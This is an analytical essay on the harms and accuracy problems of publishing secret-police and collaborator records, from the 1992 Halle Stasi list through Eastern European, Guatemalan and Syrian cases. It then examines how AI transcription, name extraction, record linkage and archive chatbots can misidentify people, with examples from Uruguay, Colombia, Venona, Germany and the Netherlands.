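In July 1992 someone anonymously sent a 112-page list of about 4,500 Stasi informers to about 30 politicians, ministries and newspapers in and around Halle, a city of some 310,000 people. The list gave the informers' real names, code names, dates of birth and fields of work. Joachim Gauck, the head of the Stasi archive, said it had not come from his agency, although it is hard to see where else the data could have come from.

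Copies of the list soon sold for 300 to 500 marks. Neues Forum, a civic movement that had helped to bring down the old regime, let anyone read the list in its offices, to end the advantage of those who already had a copy and to prevent blackmail. About 700 people came. A 27-year-old student who had waited two hours went pale and said "We have to talk" after she found a close friend's name on one of the pages.

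On 20 July the tabloid *Bild* began printing a facsimile of the whole list in its local edition, which had a print run of 195,000. People queued at the kiosks from five in the morning and offered up to ten marks for a copy. By then courts had begun ordering Neues Forum to black out individual names, but readers could find most of them in the newspaper.

The list was accurate in a narrow sense. Gauck said in August that his staff had checked 30 entries and found all of them correct. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 5% of the entries (225 people) had been wrong, a random sample of 30 would still have contained no errors about one time in five. It is also unclear how his staff chose the 30.

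"Correct" also meant only that the Stasi had registered the person. The senders warned in a preface that some people on the list had broken off contact long before, and that a few had never worked for the Stasi. One man wrote to Neues Forum that he had signed in the mid-1970s, after the Stasi arrested and humiliated him, and had never spied on anyone. Nobody could tell from his line on the list whether this was true. The list also left out two members of the state parliament whose work as informers was already established, and one of the Neues Forum activists could not find the main informer in her own case. A missing name was therefore weak evidence that someone had not been an informer.

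Raue and Reichert report no violence and no deaths, but they are not neutral. Raue represented Neues Forum before Germany's Constitutional Court, and the activist who had defended the display of the list in public edited their booklet. Gauck, who said he had mixed feelings about the publication, also saw no witch hunt and no murder or manslaughter. Even the chief prosecutor, who opposed publication and had good reason to mention any assault, spoke in a television debate of complaints about a witch hunt and of children whose parents no longer let them play together. But that debate took place only nine days after the story broke. The abuse described in most detail came from anonymous callers who rang Neues Forum and called its members traitors.

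The people named suffered mostly in their jobs and businesses. The city found 88 of its employees on the list and had interviewed 77 of them by the end of August. Of these, 56 admitted having worked for the Stasi. The city offered them agreements to leave; 46 accepted, and it dismissed the other ten without notice. This took about seven weeks. A court noted that another man had been unemployed since the publication, and that the Max Planck Society, a research organisation, had refused to hire him because of the stigma of Stasi work. A café where people used to queue onto the street had three customers when a reporter visited, because the owner's name was on the list.

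The official procedure could also harm people. The archive took so long to answer that Halle's university had 65 cases waiting for a decision. The university was cutting jobs, and the chair of one of its staff commissions feared that it would lay off people with clean records while informers kept their posts until the archive answered.

Eighteen people obtained injunctions against Neues Forum and swore that they had never worked for the Stasi. One of them, a biochemist, withdrew his case after the archive was found to hold a handwritten pledge from 1986 in which he promised to help the Stasi and chose a code name. Several others withdrew theirs after Neues Forum obtained reports on them from the archive. The small number of lawsuits does not prove that the other 4,480 or so people on the list accepted that they belonged on it, because suing cost money and drew more attention to their names.

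The courts mostly assumed that the plaintiffs' registrations were real and asked whether the public needed to know about them. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice decided that the public did not, because the list divided the people of Halle into tainted and untainted without showing what anyone had done. In 2000 the Constitutional Court found that the judges had given too little weight to free speech, but it declined to reverse the ruling. By then the litigation had cost Neues Forum 93,000 marks. *Bild* had reached far more readers than Neues Forum and had sold many newspapers.

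Ten years after the list appeared, the café owner was still in business. A wine merchant on the list had sold 1,000 bottles of sparkling wine with labels that made fun of the list, and others on it ran a department store, a football club and a music festival. This picture may be too cheerful, because Reichert's examples are local celebrities who stayed and did well. Someone who had lost a job at 50 and moved away would be harder to find.

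The city talked more about the list than about what the informers had done. The regional newspaper printed every letter it received on the subject and invited informers and dissidents to a round table. The chairs for a former party secretary and a full-time Stasi officer stayed empty. The mayor said that everyone took great care to avoid talking directly to the accused. Hovestädt similarly writes that in Germany as a whole, exposing informers became common but did not quite produce the hoped-for conversation about who had been responsible for what.

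### Longer lists with less in them

The lists that came out elsewhere in Eastern Europe were harder to check than the one in Halle.

| Release | Number of names | Who released them | What an entry showed | A known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halle, 1992 | About 4,500 | Anonymous senders, then Neues Forum and *Bild* | Registration as an informer, with code name and field of work | 56 city employees lost their jobs |
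| Czechoslovakia, 1992 (Cibulka) | About 160,000 | A former dissident, in his own newspaper | Registration in one of several categories, including candidates for recruitment | People on the list went to court to clear their names |
| Poland, 1992 | 64 | The interior minister | The ministry's belief that the person had been an agent | Parliament dismissed the government |
| Poland, 2005 (Wildstein) | About 160,000 | A journalist, then unknown people online | A file under that name, without the reason for it | A rush of requests to the archive |
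| Latvia, 2018 | More than 4,000 | The national archives, by law | A card in the index of KGB agents | Public denials by well-known people |

Petr Cibulka published his lists in June 1992, when Czechoslovakia was already screening officials with secret police files that ordinary citizens could not see. President Václav Havel had pointed out that an accusation was hard to verify in public while the file behind it stayed closed, and the lists made this problem much bigger. In Halle, by contrast, someone who objected to an entry could apply to the archive, and about 300 suspected informers did so within weeks. Danielson notes that Czechs got even a limited right to see their files only in 1996, and that the law covered just 60,000 of them. For four years, most people on the lists had no easy way to prove that the police had merely considered recruiting them. The novelist Zdena Salivarová, who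 had published banned Czech books from exile in Canada, found her name there, sued the interior ministry and won, but most people did not have her fame or determination.

Poland's first list was far shorter but did more political damage. In 1992 parliament asked the interior minister to check high officials, and he produced 64 names, including that of the sitting president, Lech Wałęsa. Parliament voted the government out the same night. According to Danielson, about half of the Polish files were gone by then and the rest included forgeries, so checking them could not settle whether the list was accurate. The list did harm because a minister in a shaky government had selected the names and his opponents saw it as a political weapon, and the number of names had little to do with it.

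In early 2005 the journalist Bronisław Wildstein copied an index from the Institute of National Remembrance, which keeps Poland's secret police files, and passed it to colleagues. It soon appeared on the internet. The index was a tool for finding files, so it listed officers, informers and people the police had only considered recruiting together in alphabetical order. It did not distinguish between them and gave no dates of birth. The public still called it a list of agents, and someone with a common name could not show that an entry referred to another person until the institute had checked.

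Latvia's release of secret police records was official, lawful and 27 years late, but it had one of the same problems as the leaks. When the KGB left the country in 1991, part of its card index stayed behind, in containers that Latvians called the "Cheka bags" after an early name for the Soviet secret police. Politicians argued about the cards for a generation before the national archives put them online in December 2018. A card could show that an officer had registered someone as an agent, but the working files that might show what, if anything, the agent had reported had mostly gone to Moscow. By 2018 many of the people on the cards were dead, so they were safe from revenge but could not respond.

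This evidence does not establish whether anyone on the Czech, Polish and Latvian lists was attacked or died by suicide. Only a study that followed the people listed could do that, and without one, a lack of reports is not evidence that no one was harmed.

### Violence against those who disclose

On 24 April 1998, the Guatemalan bishop Juan Gerardi presented a Catholic Church report on the killings and disappearances of the country's civil war. The report blamed most of them on the army and its allies. Two days later, attackers beat Gerardi to death at his home. In 2001, a court convicted three military men and a priest over the murder.

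De Maizière had worried that victims would take revenge on informers, but in Guatemala the person killed was Gerardi, who had published the findings. The difference lies largely in who still had power. Hovestädt points out that in Germany the people who had benefited from the Stasi had lost all access to power, and the state they had served no longer existed. Guatemala's 1996 peace agreement ended the war but left the army in place, and some of the army's members had a great deal to lose from an investigation. The murder did not stop the disclosures. A UN-backed truth commission published its own report ten months later, although its mandate did not allow it to assign blame to individuals.

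In 2005 investigators in Guatemala accidentally found an archive of the National Police, containing tens of millions of pages, in a police facility. Guatemala gave the public unrestricted access to it. Twelve years later, Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive told Matthews that she had not yet heard of any public objection to the open access. Prosecutors had used the records against five or six people for human rights violations, and the police archive employed investigators who searched it for evidence of crimes.

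Doyle suggested two reasons for the lack of protest. The Guatemalan police had been more interested in people's politics than in their private lives, so the files contained fewer humiliating details than the Stasi's. Many left-wing dissidents had also said openly after the peace agreement that they had belonged to armed groups, so finding this in their files was not news. This fits the finding from Central Europe that a confession does more good if it comes before exposure. However, Doyle campaigns for open archives, and her having heard no objections is weak evidence that nobody was afraid. Someone whom the files call a guerrilla or an informer may think it wiser not to complain in public. The archive was also subject to political interference, and in 2018 the government removed the director who had run it since its early years.

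Syria may be a more dangerous place to release names than any of these. When Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in December 2024, people looking for missing relatives entered prisons and intelligence offices that the guards had abandoned, and took or photographed some of the files scattered on the floors. Copies and leaks have circulated since, often with no one able to confirm that a page was genuine or show the rest of the file. An informer's report in Syria could lead to death under torture, whereas in East Germany it might cost someone a career or a few years in prison. Bereaved Syrian families therefore have a much stronger motive for revenge, and many people there have guns.

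Syria has seen many revenge killings since then, but the killers did not necessarily use files to find their victims. In March 2025 gunmen killed some 1,400 people on the coast, most of them civilians from the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. Attackers can choose victims by religion without consulting files. Even when the victim was an informer, the killer may not have learned this from a file, because neighbours often knew or guessed who had worked for the security services.

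To attribute a killing to a leak, an investigator would have to show that the victim's name appeared in a leaked document, that the killers knew this before the attack, and that they had not already targeted the victim for another reason. It is not known whether any of the killings in Syria meet this standard. Finding out will be hard because victims' families have good reason to conceal their relatives' work for the secret police, and killers may produce a file afterwards to justify the killing.

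### How much a quiet case can prove

These cases are most useful for tracing how harm happens. Riege's death shows that exposure can contribute to a suicide even when colleagues stand by the person. In Halle the harm came mainly through employers and customers, and in Guatemala it fell on the person who brought the news. One good case can show that a kind of harm is possible but not how often it happens, partly because some cases are more likely to become known than others. Newspapers around the world reported Riege's death because he was a member of parliament, but the suicide of a caretaker whose neighbours had stopped greeting him would probably not have made the news.

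A case without deaths is also limited evidence that releasing a longer list would be safe. Suppose that everyone on the Halle list ran the same small risk of being killed because of it. If that risk had been more than about 1 in 1,500, a list of 4,500 names would have led to at least one killing more than 95% of the time. So if there really were none, the risk was probably lower than that. But a risk just under 1 in 1,500 could still mean more than 100 killings for a list of 160,000 names like Cibulka's or Wildstein's. That figure is an upper limit based on Halle, not an estimate of what happened in Prague or Warsaw.

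Suicides are even harder to judge, because some people on any long list will take their own lives for other reasons. If 20 in every 100,000 adults do so each year, a list of 4,500 people would include about one suicide a year. If exposure doubled the rate, there would be about two, and nobody could tell from the number alone that the list had played a part.

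## How AI reads, links and searches an archive

Cibulka and Wildstein could each release about 160,000 names because somebody had already drawn up a list. In many other archives, the names are scattered through reports, interrogation records and letters that would have to be read one at a time. AI can now build the missing index by turning each scan into text, picking out names, dates and places, matching entries that refer to the same person, and making the results searchable. A mistake at an early step usually carries over into the later ones.

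### Scanning and transcription

Software can't search unscanned pages, and most archives have scanned only a small part of their holdings. The archivist Bettina Joergens reports in the State Archives of Belgium's *Open Data and AI. New chances for Archives?* (2026) that the state archives of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, have digitised roughly 10 to 15% of theirs. Gaps like these hurt people whose records contradict each other, such as Christa Wolf, whose early Stasi file is misleading on its own.

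The next step is transcription. For about a decade, most projects used small programs that recognise text one line at a time, according to *A Free Lunch?* (2026), a study of one such program. Large vision-language models can transcribe a whole page at once. The newspaper *Die Zeit* used one, Google's Gemini, on the Nazi Party's cards. These models rely on both the image and what they have learned about which words usually follow which. This helps them read smudged words, but it also means they can write text that isn't on the page.

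Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the text divided by the length of the correct text. On printed text, the best models already rival people. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), which used German patents from 1877 to 1918, Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed more accurately than human research assistants in 27 of 41 volumes. Newer models probably do better.

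Handwriting is harder for AI to read. Researchers trained a system to transcribe the 14,600 pages of Notre-Dame's medieval Latin registers, and it recognises between 88% and 94% of characters, according to The Straits Times' *AI cracks centuries-old ciphers in historical archives* (2026). *WildHandBench* (2026) tested 18 general models on handwritten text, tables and formulas, and the best scored 71.85%. That score combines several measures, so it can't be compared directly with the Notre-Dame figure.

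The most relevant tests come from Uruguay, where a military dictatorship ruled from 1973 to 1985. Microfilms of its records lay in boxes until the defence minister, Azucena Berrutti, discovered them in 2006, according to *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (2025). The Berrutti Archive has more than 3 million pages, mostly typed. The scans are purely black and white, with no greys, which makes faint or stained text especially hard to read.

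Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 18 systems on 175 of these pages. A version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median error rate, 1.72%, but its average was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages. Some models skipped whole blocks of text. Others reached a long row of dots and repeated themselves from there on. A historian who checked ten pages at random might see none of these failures and conclude that the whole transcription was excellent.

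### Why names come out worst

Even a low error rate can damage many names. If a system gets 2% of characters wrong, and the errors fall at random, a 12-letter name comes out intact about 78% of the time (0.98¹²). In practice, errors tend to be concentrated in names.

In *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) marked 5,209 names, dates and other details on the same 175 pages and counted how many each system reproduced exactly. The table shows the results for four systems. Qwen 3.6 is a general model, Chandra-OCR is a vision-language model built for documents, and the other two are traditional text-recognition programs.

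| Detail | Qwen 3.6 | Chandra-OCR | DocTR | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 90.7% | 91.0% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Dates | 86.6% | 84.9% | 63.6% | 47.8% |
| Organisations | 85.4% | 86.1% | 55.7% | 54.0% |
| People | 84.9% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 44.3% |
| Identification numbers | 79.2% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 35.4% |

A model can often guess a blurred "Montevideo" from the rest of the sentence, but context rarely helps with a surname or a file number. Apart from Qwen 3.6, no system got more than about 59% of personal names exactly right. Letting Qwen 3.6 reason before it answered cut its score for names from 85% to 59%. The archive is too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers. These figures may therefore understate what is possible today.

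Qwen 3.6 is more accurate than DocTR but much slower, taking 53.9 seconds a page compared with 0.57. At those speeds, one machine would take about five years to transcribe 3 million pages with Qwen 3.6 and about 20 days with DocTR. An archive with little money may well choose DocTR, even though it misses almost half the names.

A misread name mainly hurts families. A woman who searches for her missing brother and gets no result may conclude that the archive has nothing on him. But many of the errors are small. DocTR often got accents and the letter ñ wrong, and it rose from thirteenth place to fourth when Mariño and colleagues accepted names with up to two wrong characters. A search that tolerates small errors would therefore find many of the misread names.

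Invented names are more dangerous. Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models added people to lists of names even when the page was clear, and sometimes replaced one person or country with another. In a secret police archive, such a list might contain suspects or informers, and a real person may well have the invented name. The usual measures mostly miss these errors, because one extra name barely changes the character error rate and the table above counts only names that were really on the page. Neither study gives a rate for invented names, although an archive would need one before it published an index.

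The models had instructions to mark unreadable text as illegible, but often wrote plausible words instead. Different models wrote different words for the same unreadable patch, so an archive could run two systems on every page and have a person check where they disagree. This would not catch a mistake that both systems make. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining systems but have not yet tested it.

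A language model can also correct the transcription afterwards. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) stresses that a correction must preserve what the source says, and notes that results have varied widely with language, period and type of document. An obvious risk is that the model will replace a rare surname with a common one.

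### Sorting names by role

Once the documents are converted to text, software must identify names, dates and addresses, and work out what part each person played. Relatives of Uruguay's disappeared used to do this by hand. Ignacio Errandonea, a member of their association, spent many hours reading microfilm and filled notebooks, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Reviving Latin American Dictatorship Archives Through Technology*.

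Since 2018, students and staff at Uruguay's Universidad de la República have worked on these records in a project called Cruzar. One team wrote software that finds names, addresses and occupations in the files of OCOA, a military agency that persecuted and tortured dissidents. The software identifies and classifies parts of a document correctly 95% of the time. Another tool recognises official stamps, so researchers can trace which office a document came from and connect it to others that nobody had read alongside it.

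If software reads each part of a form with 95% accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets all ten parts of a ten-part form right only about 60% of the time. The worst mistakes concern roles, since the same page may name a prisoner, the neighbour who reported him and the officer who questioned him. If the software mixes them up, a victim can appear in the index as an informer. Wildstein's list caused the same problem, though no software was involved, because it did not separate informers from the other people it named.

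Argentina's National Memory Archive is experimenting with machine learning on military and police records, and researchers in Chile are using AI on documents from the Pinochet years. LatinAmerican Post reports that such tools already help legal investigations, but it doesn't name a case, so their contribution is hard to judge.

In Guatemala, a research association called AVANCSO plans to digitise its records of social and indigenous movements, possibly with AI. At an Open Knowledge Foundation round table in 2026, a speaker advised AVANCSO to set up a committee to decide what to make public. The head of a Chilean photo archive told the same meeting that tens of thousands of bots had been visiting his site to collect images for AI. If an archive later corrects a wrong label, it has no way to correct the copies that bots have already taken.

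### How many people share a name

Record linkage uses a computer to decide whether entries in different records refer to the same person or event. A reader looking up a grandfather makes the same kind of decision, on a smaller scale, when judging whether two records are both about him.

Suppose an index has 10 million cards and one person in 50,000 has the grandfather's name. About 200 cards will carry that name. People born between 1870 and 1924 have about 20,000 possible birth dates, so a search by name and full date of birth would turn up a stranger about one time in a hundred (200 ÷ 20,000).

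The reliability of a match also depends on how many of the people searched for actually have a card. Suppose readers search for 1,000 people. If 100 of them have a card, the search will return those 100 and about nine false matches. If only ten have a card, it will return those ten and about ten false matches, so about half the matches will be wrong. An index of a mass party is therefore safer to search than a list of informers, even when both are equally accurate.

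The figure of 0.01 assumes that names and birth dates are unrelated and that births are spread evenly over the years. Neither assumption is quite true. If a first name was in fashion for only ten years, the birth dates of the 200 people who have it fall among about 3,650 days, and the expected number of chance matches rises to about 0.05. Parents may also name a child after the saint on whose day it was born, which ties the name to the date even more closely.

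Mistaken matches are a bigger problem within families and villages, especially when a record gives a home town but no date of birth. Cousins may share a grandfather's full name. In a village of 1,000 men, if one in 20 has a certain surname and one in 25 has a certain first name, about two men will have both, assuming first names and surnames are unrelated. The national rate of one in 50,000 would predict only 0.02. A mistaken match is therefore most likely to harm a relative or neighbour of the right person, in a place where everyone will hear about it.

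Transcription errors make the choice harder. If the software is as accurate as Qwen 3.6 was on the Uruguayan pages, the name and the date will both be right about 74% of the time (0.849 × 0.866, if the errors are unrelated), so a search that accepts only exact matches will miss about a quarter of the records it should find. Accepting one wrong digit in the date would recover some of these. But about 30 other dates between 1870 and 1924 differ from, say, 14 May 1912 by a single digit, so the expected number of strangers who match rises from 0.01 to about 0.3. Relatives looking for a missing man might accept that many false leads, but a newspaper about to print a name should not.

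### Counting Colombia's victims

Colombia has linked records on a very large scale, mainly to count victims rather than to expose anyone. The 2016 peace agreement with the FARC created both the truth commission and a tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP). From 2020 to 2022 the two worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, on a project described in HRDAG's *Data integration and statistical estimation*. They merged records from more than 100 databases, according to HRDAG's *Analyzing patterns of violence in Colombia using more than 100 databases*.

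No single list of victims was enough. GIJN reports that when one research team published its report on the conflict in 2013, some relatives of victims told the researchers "We are not there". The team kept working, and its database came to include 80,514 enforced disappearances. Gargiulo et al. (2024), in *verdata*, explain that such lists are rarely complete and are not random samples. For example, a group with an office in one town will hear about more of the killings there, and a killing that left no witnesses may not appear on any list.

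Merging lists with a million records between them means comparing about 500 billion pairs, too many to check one by one. The project's method report, JEP-CEV-HRDAG (2022), describes how the team cleaned the data and then sorted the records into blocks. Blocking means comparing only records that already have something in common, such as a similar name or the same place and year. If the software misses a link, it counts one victim twice, while a false link merges two dead people into one, so that one family's relative is missing from the record.

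The overlaps between the lists also help estimate how many victims appear on none of them. Suppose a church has a list of 600 victims, a prosecutor has a list of 500, and 300 people are on both. The church has found 300 of the prosecutor's 500, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all victims, the total is 600 ÷ 0.6, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 people, so about 200 are missing from both.

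This works only if being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is often untrue of real lists. If the church sends families on to the prosecutor, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If people who trust the church avoid the prosecutor, the estimate will be too high. With more than two lists, statisticians can study the pattern of overlaps and partly correct for these links between lists.

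Linkage errors also affect the estimate. If the software in this example matched only 240 of the 300 people who appear on both lists, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,250.

According to the truth commission's final report, the merged data contained 450,664 people killed between 1985 and 2018, and the project estimated the real number at about 800,000. It documented 121,768 victims of enforced disappearance and estimated about 210,000. If these estimates are right, more than 40% of the victims in each group were on none of the lists. The estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check, but later counts have also gone up. In April 2026 the tribunal raised its figure for "false positives", civilians whom soldiers killed and passed off as guerrillas, from 6,402 to 7,837, according to The Bogotá Post's *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*.

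A national total can be accurate even if the records behind it contain mistakes that would be serious for an individual. If the software counts one victim twice and merges two others into one, the total is still right, but those people's records are wrong. A commission can also publish a total without naming anyone. Colombia's project is therefore good evidence that record linkage can reveal the scale of violence, but it provides little evidence about whether the same methods are accurate enough to accuse someone.

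### Old ciphers and Soviet cover names

AI can also help decipher coded documents. In 1809 Napoleon sent one of his generals a coded message about the positions of French and allied troops, which remained unsolved for more than 200 years. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 Carter Church, an engineer who knew very little about codebreaking, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

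Ciphers suit AI because the solution is easy to check. A wrong key produces gibberish, while a key that turns two dozen lines of symbols into a sensible military report is almost certainly right. The historian Benjamin Breen argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that current models do best on problems whose solutions people can clearly prove or disprove. Arguments last longer when no such check exists. For example, researchers dispute a recent study's claim to have decoded the script of the ancient Indus civilisation, according to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026).

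A proposal from late 2026 would use AI on a problem of the second kind, identifying Americans who appear only under cover names in Soviet intelligence telegrams from the Second World War. The American project Venona decoded the telegrams and helped to expose the atomic spies Julius Rosenberg and Klaus Fuchs. From 1995 onwards, the US government released translations of nearly 3,000 messages. In the magazine *National Review*, a writer named Flynn argued that the government should declassify the remaining intercepts and let independent researchers analyse them with AI. The main reason, according to Charter 97's Russian summary, *ИИ может раскрыть имена советских шпионов, скрытые в секретных архивах США* (2026), is that nearly half of the Americans with cover names in the published messages remain unidentified.

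The proposal involves two tasks. The first is to decode messages that nobody has read. Soviet clerks encrypted them with one-time pads, tables of random numbers that they were supposed to use only once. Codebreakers could read some messages because the Soviets had issued thousands of duplicate pads in 1942. If the Soviets had used each pad only once, the system would have been unbreakable, according to History News Network. AI can't decode a message whose pad was used only once, because without the pad every possible message of the same length is equally likely. It might help where the Soviets reused a pad. But when a contributor to MuckRock, a website for public-records requests, asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for the undecoded messages, the agency refused and said they were still top secret.

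The second task is to identify the person behind a cover name, which is record linkage with very little information. A message might mention that an agent changed jobs in the spring or has a brother in the army. Clues that fit only one person in a million would still fit about 140 Americans in 1945. Investigators can narrow the list if they know where the agent worked, and AI could compare the clues with far more personnel files, passenger lists and newspapers than any human team could. Inconsistent spelling would be a smaller problem. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014), an index of the cover names, notes that the sources spell Russian names in different ways.

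Venona ran from 1943 to 1980, partly because the FBI, the CIA and their British counterparts hoped to identify more of the cover names, according to Benson's history for the NSA. Some of the identifications they made are still disputed. A note on one message says that the agent "Ales" was "probably Alger Hiss", a State Department official. John Lowenthal, a law professor who had volunteered for Hiss's defence as a student, rejected this as factually wrong. *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, published in The Nation, also questioned the NSA's view that the messages had settled the matter.

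Even when a file gives a person's real name, it may remain unclear what that person did. Frederick Flott, an American diplomat who also worked for the CIA, appears in a smuggled KGB archive. According to Eckel's *The KGB's Man At State, Or A Double Agent?*, the KGB tried for years to recruit him, and it is unclear whether it succeeded or whether he was a double agent. Flott died in 2006 and can't explain himself, and the same would be true of nearly everyone an AI might identify from Venona. A model choosing between several candidates could write a convincing case for any of them, and the relatives of the person it chose would have no court in which to answer.

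The proposal also matters for archives that release files with only code names. If software can connect a code name with a workplace, a street and a date, removing the real name protects people less than it used to.

### Search results and written answers

The last step is search, which ordinarily returns a list of documents that the reader has to open. Some archives now offer a chatbot that answers questions in full sentences. Finn and Khosrowi describe how these chatbots work in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*. The software finds documents that seem relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes a short answer with references. This keeps the answer closer to the sources than if the model relied only on its training, but the answer can still contain errors.

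The European Parliament archives' chatbot uses at most ten documents for each answer. It chooses them from about 75,000 files whose quality staff have checked, out of 1.5 million. The answers are worded confidently, and readers can easily forget the files that were not used.

Finn and Khosrowi argue that archive chatbots blur the difference between finding sources and writing history. A historian chooses sources for stated reasons, asks who wrote them and why, compares them with other evidence and considers what is missing. A chatbot skips or rushes through most of this, but its answer looks like finished historical work. The archives' publicity adds to the confusion. The European Parliament invited citizens to "chat directly" with its documents, and a pilot chatbot at the US National Archives introduced itself as an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some staff. One enthusiast wrote online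 that history was finally available without anyone filtering it.

Finn and Khosrowi consider the objection that people have always misread archives, and reply that chatbots make the problem worse because they are more prone to error than human experts and their choices are harder to inspect. The claim about errors may not stay true. Breen wrote in September 2026 that historians working with the newest models could make numerous advances, which he thought had not been possible a year earlier. But better models don't remove the main problem, since even a perfect summary of ten documents is still only a summary of those ten. The evidence about readers is also thin. Finn and Khosrowi rely mostly on social media comments, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who use an archive's chatbot understand the past less well than people who use its catalogue.

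In an archive of repression, a reader may ask whether a particular man was an informer. A search would list three reports that contain his name, and the reader would have to read them to learn more. A chatbot might answer yes, even though the transcription could contain an invented name, the record linkage could have confused him with his cousin, or the officer who wrote the report could have been lying. Citations help only if the reader checks them against the scanned pages.

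Finn and Khosrowi recommend that archives state plainly how many documents an answer draws on, keep searching separate from interpretation, and call the result a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. For questions about named people, an archive could go further and have the chatbot return only the scans. This would be less convenient, but readers would see what the police wrote before deciding whether to believe it.

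## Two AI-assisted releases of wartime records in Germany and the Netherlands

Germany and the Netherlands both use AI to read these records. Anyone with the right newspaper subscription can now search the Nazi Party's membership cards from home. To search the Dutch files on people suspected of collaborating with the German occupiers, visitors have to book a computer in a reading room, and they may not print or photograph anything. Access differs because of who held copies, and because a Dutch file may name many people while a German card is about one.

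### Who held the copies

Until 1994 the United States kept the cards in the Berlin Document Center, which released information about members only for official purposes, such as prosecuting war criminals. When Germany's Federal Archives were about to take over the centre, many people feared that Germany would lock the records away or show them only selectively. Hollmann, president of the Federal Archives, writes that the Americans therefore microfilmed the whole collection before the handover and gave the films to their own National Archives.

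The fear turned out to be mostly wrong. The Federal Archives opened the cards to applicants under German law, and hundreds of thousands of private individuals have since asked about their families. But the films stayed in Washington, where German access rules did not apply. After the US National Archives put them online in March 2026, the Federal Archives could no longer decide who saw a card or when.

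The American website briefly crashed under the demand, and people who got in found it hard to search. *Die Zeit* opened its own search tool in early April, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* followed a month later, according to Arens. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild* now have tools as well. Some cover more than party membership. *Der Spiegel* added files on the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, with about 592,000 names, although the SS and its military branch had more than a million members.

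The Dutch files have stayed under the control of one institution, the Dutch National Archives in The Hague. They belong to the Central Archive for Special Jurisdiction (CABR), which covers about 425,000 people whom the authorities investigated after the war for collaboration. According to *The War in Court Consortium*, a page from NIOD, the Dutch institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies, the files take up nearly four kilometres and include witness statements, diaries and pleas for clemency. Most cases ended with the charges dropped. Special courts and tribunals convicted 20% of the suspects, and almost 1,900 people went to prison for ten years or more.

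The National Archives began scanning the files in September 2023 and planned to put the first of them online in January 2025. On 26 November 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority sent a warning letter. Ten days later, according to the ministry note *Aanbieden wetsvoorstel wijziging Archiefwet aan de MR van 23 januari*, the education minister announced an urgent change in the law. The archive postponed publication.

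A single letter from a regulator stopped the Dutch release, but no German authority could have stopped the American one. Keeping a copy of records abroad helps protect them from a government that wants to hide its past, but it also prevents a government with better reasons for caution from restricting access.

### Reading 16 million pages

The American scans came as 5,442 PDF files of roughly 3,000 pages each, or about 16 million pages. GIJN reports that *Die Zeit* turned them into a searchable database within a few weeks. Its team combined several text-recognition systems but relied heavily on Gemini, which could read cards that mixed typefaces with Kurrent and Sütterlin, two old German scripts. Andreas Loos, the head of the newspaper's data science and AI desk, had expected handwriting to be the biggest problem, but the cost and performance of the servers were bigger ones.

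Gemini occasionally invented text. It also added explanations when it had only been asked to transcribe. Where a card had "D.", for example, the transcription might add "Düsseldorf" in brackets. Loos notes that this can help a search, but it is a guess, since a clerk could also have used "D." for Dresden or Dortmund.

The newspaper asked readers to report mistakes by email and corrected hundreds of records as a result. Loos found the transcription highly accurate but said accuracy was not always easy to assess. He gave no error rate, so it is unclear what share of the errors has been corrected. The index has more than 12 million records. If one in a thousand had a serious mistake, there would be more than 12,000 mistakes, and a few hundred corrections would fix only a small fraction of them.

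Emails from readers also reveal some kinds of mistake much better than others. If the software misreads a surname, the family that would recognise the error may never find the card. The Canadian news channel CP24 reports in *You can find out what your family did under Hitler's Germany* that *Der Spiegel*'s search engine can find misspelled or incomplete names, which should help. An invented word is easier to catch because a reader who knows the old scripts can compare the transcription with the image of the card.

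If the surviving cards cover about 90% of memberships, around a million of the 10.2 million members would be missing even if every error in the database were corrected. Readers can also pick the wrong card. Gregor Aisch, a data journalist at *Die Zeit*, says a matching date of birth makes a reader's conclusion very safe, but a great-grandchild may not know the date.

### Names without files

Unable to publish the files in January 2025, the Dutch archive published a list of the 425,000 names instead. Within days, the newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the list included Dutch Jews whom the Nazis had deported to the death camps. The historian Karin van Coevorden found members of her own family on it and suggested that witnesses had been listed among the suspects (DutchNews, *National archive warns of mistakes in list of WWII collaborators*, 2025). Reading the cards more accurately would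 not have prevented this kind of error.

The archive explained that it had taken the names from the card index of the special courts, which also contained people whom nobody had suspected or accused. The index was therefore not purely a list of suspects, much as Wildstein's list in Poland was not a list of agents, and transcribing it without errors would not have solved this problem.

The archive had warned that a listed person was not necessarily guilty. About 340,000 of the 425,000 people investigated were never convicted. But readers could not easily find out whether a relative had been convicted. They had to make an appointment in The Hague and give a good reason for wanting to see the file, and demand was so high that the archive stopped making appointments.

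For a time, the public could see the names, but hardly anyone could read the files behind them. Havel had complained about the same situation in Czechoslovakia in 1992. The authority's warning was meant to protect people in the files, and it probably did protect witnesses and children. But for someone wrongly taken for a collaborator, having only their name online may have been worse than having the whole file online or nothing at all.

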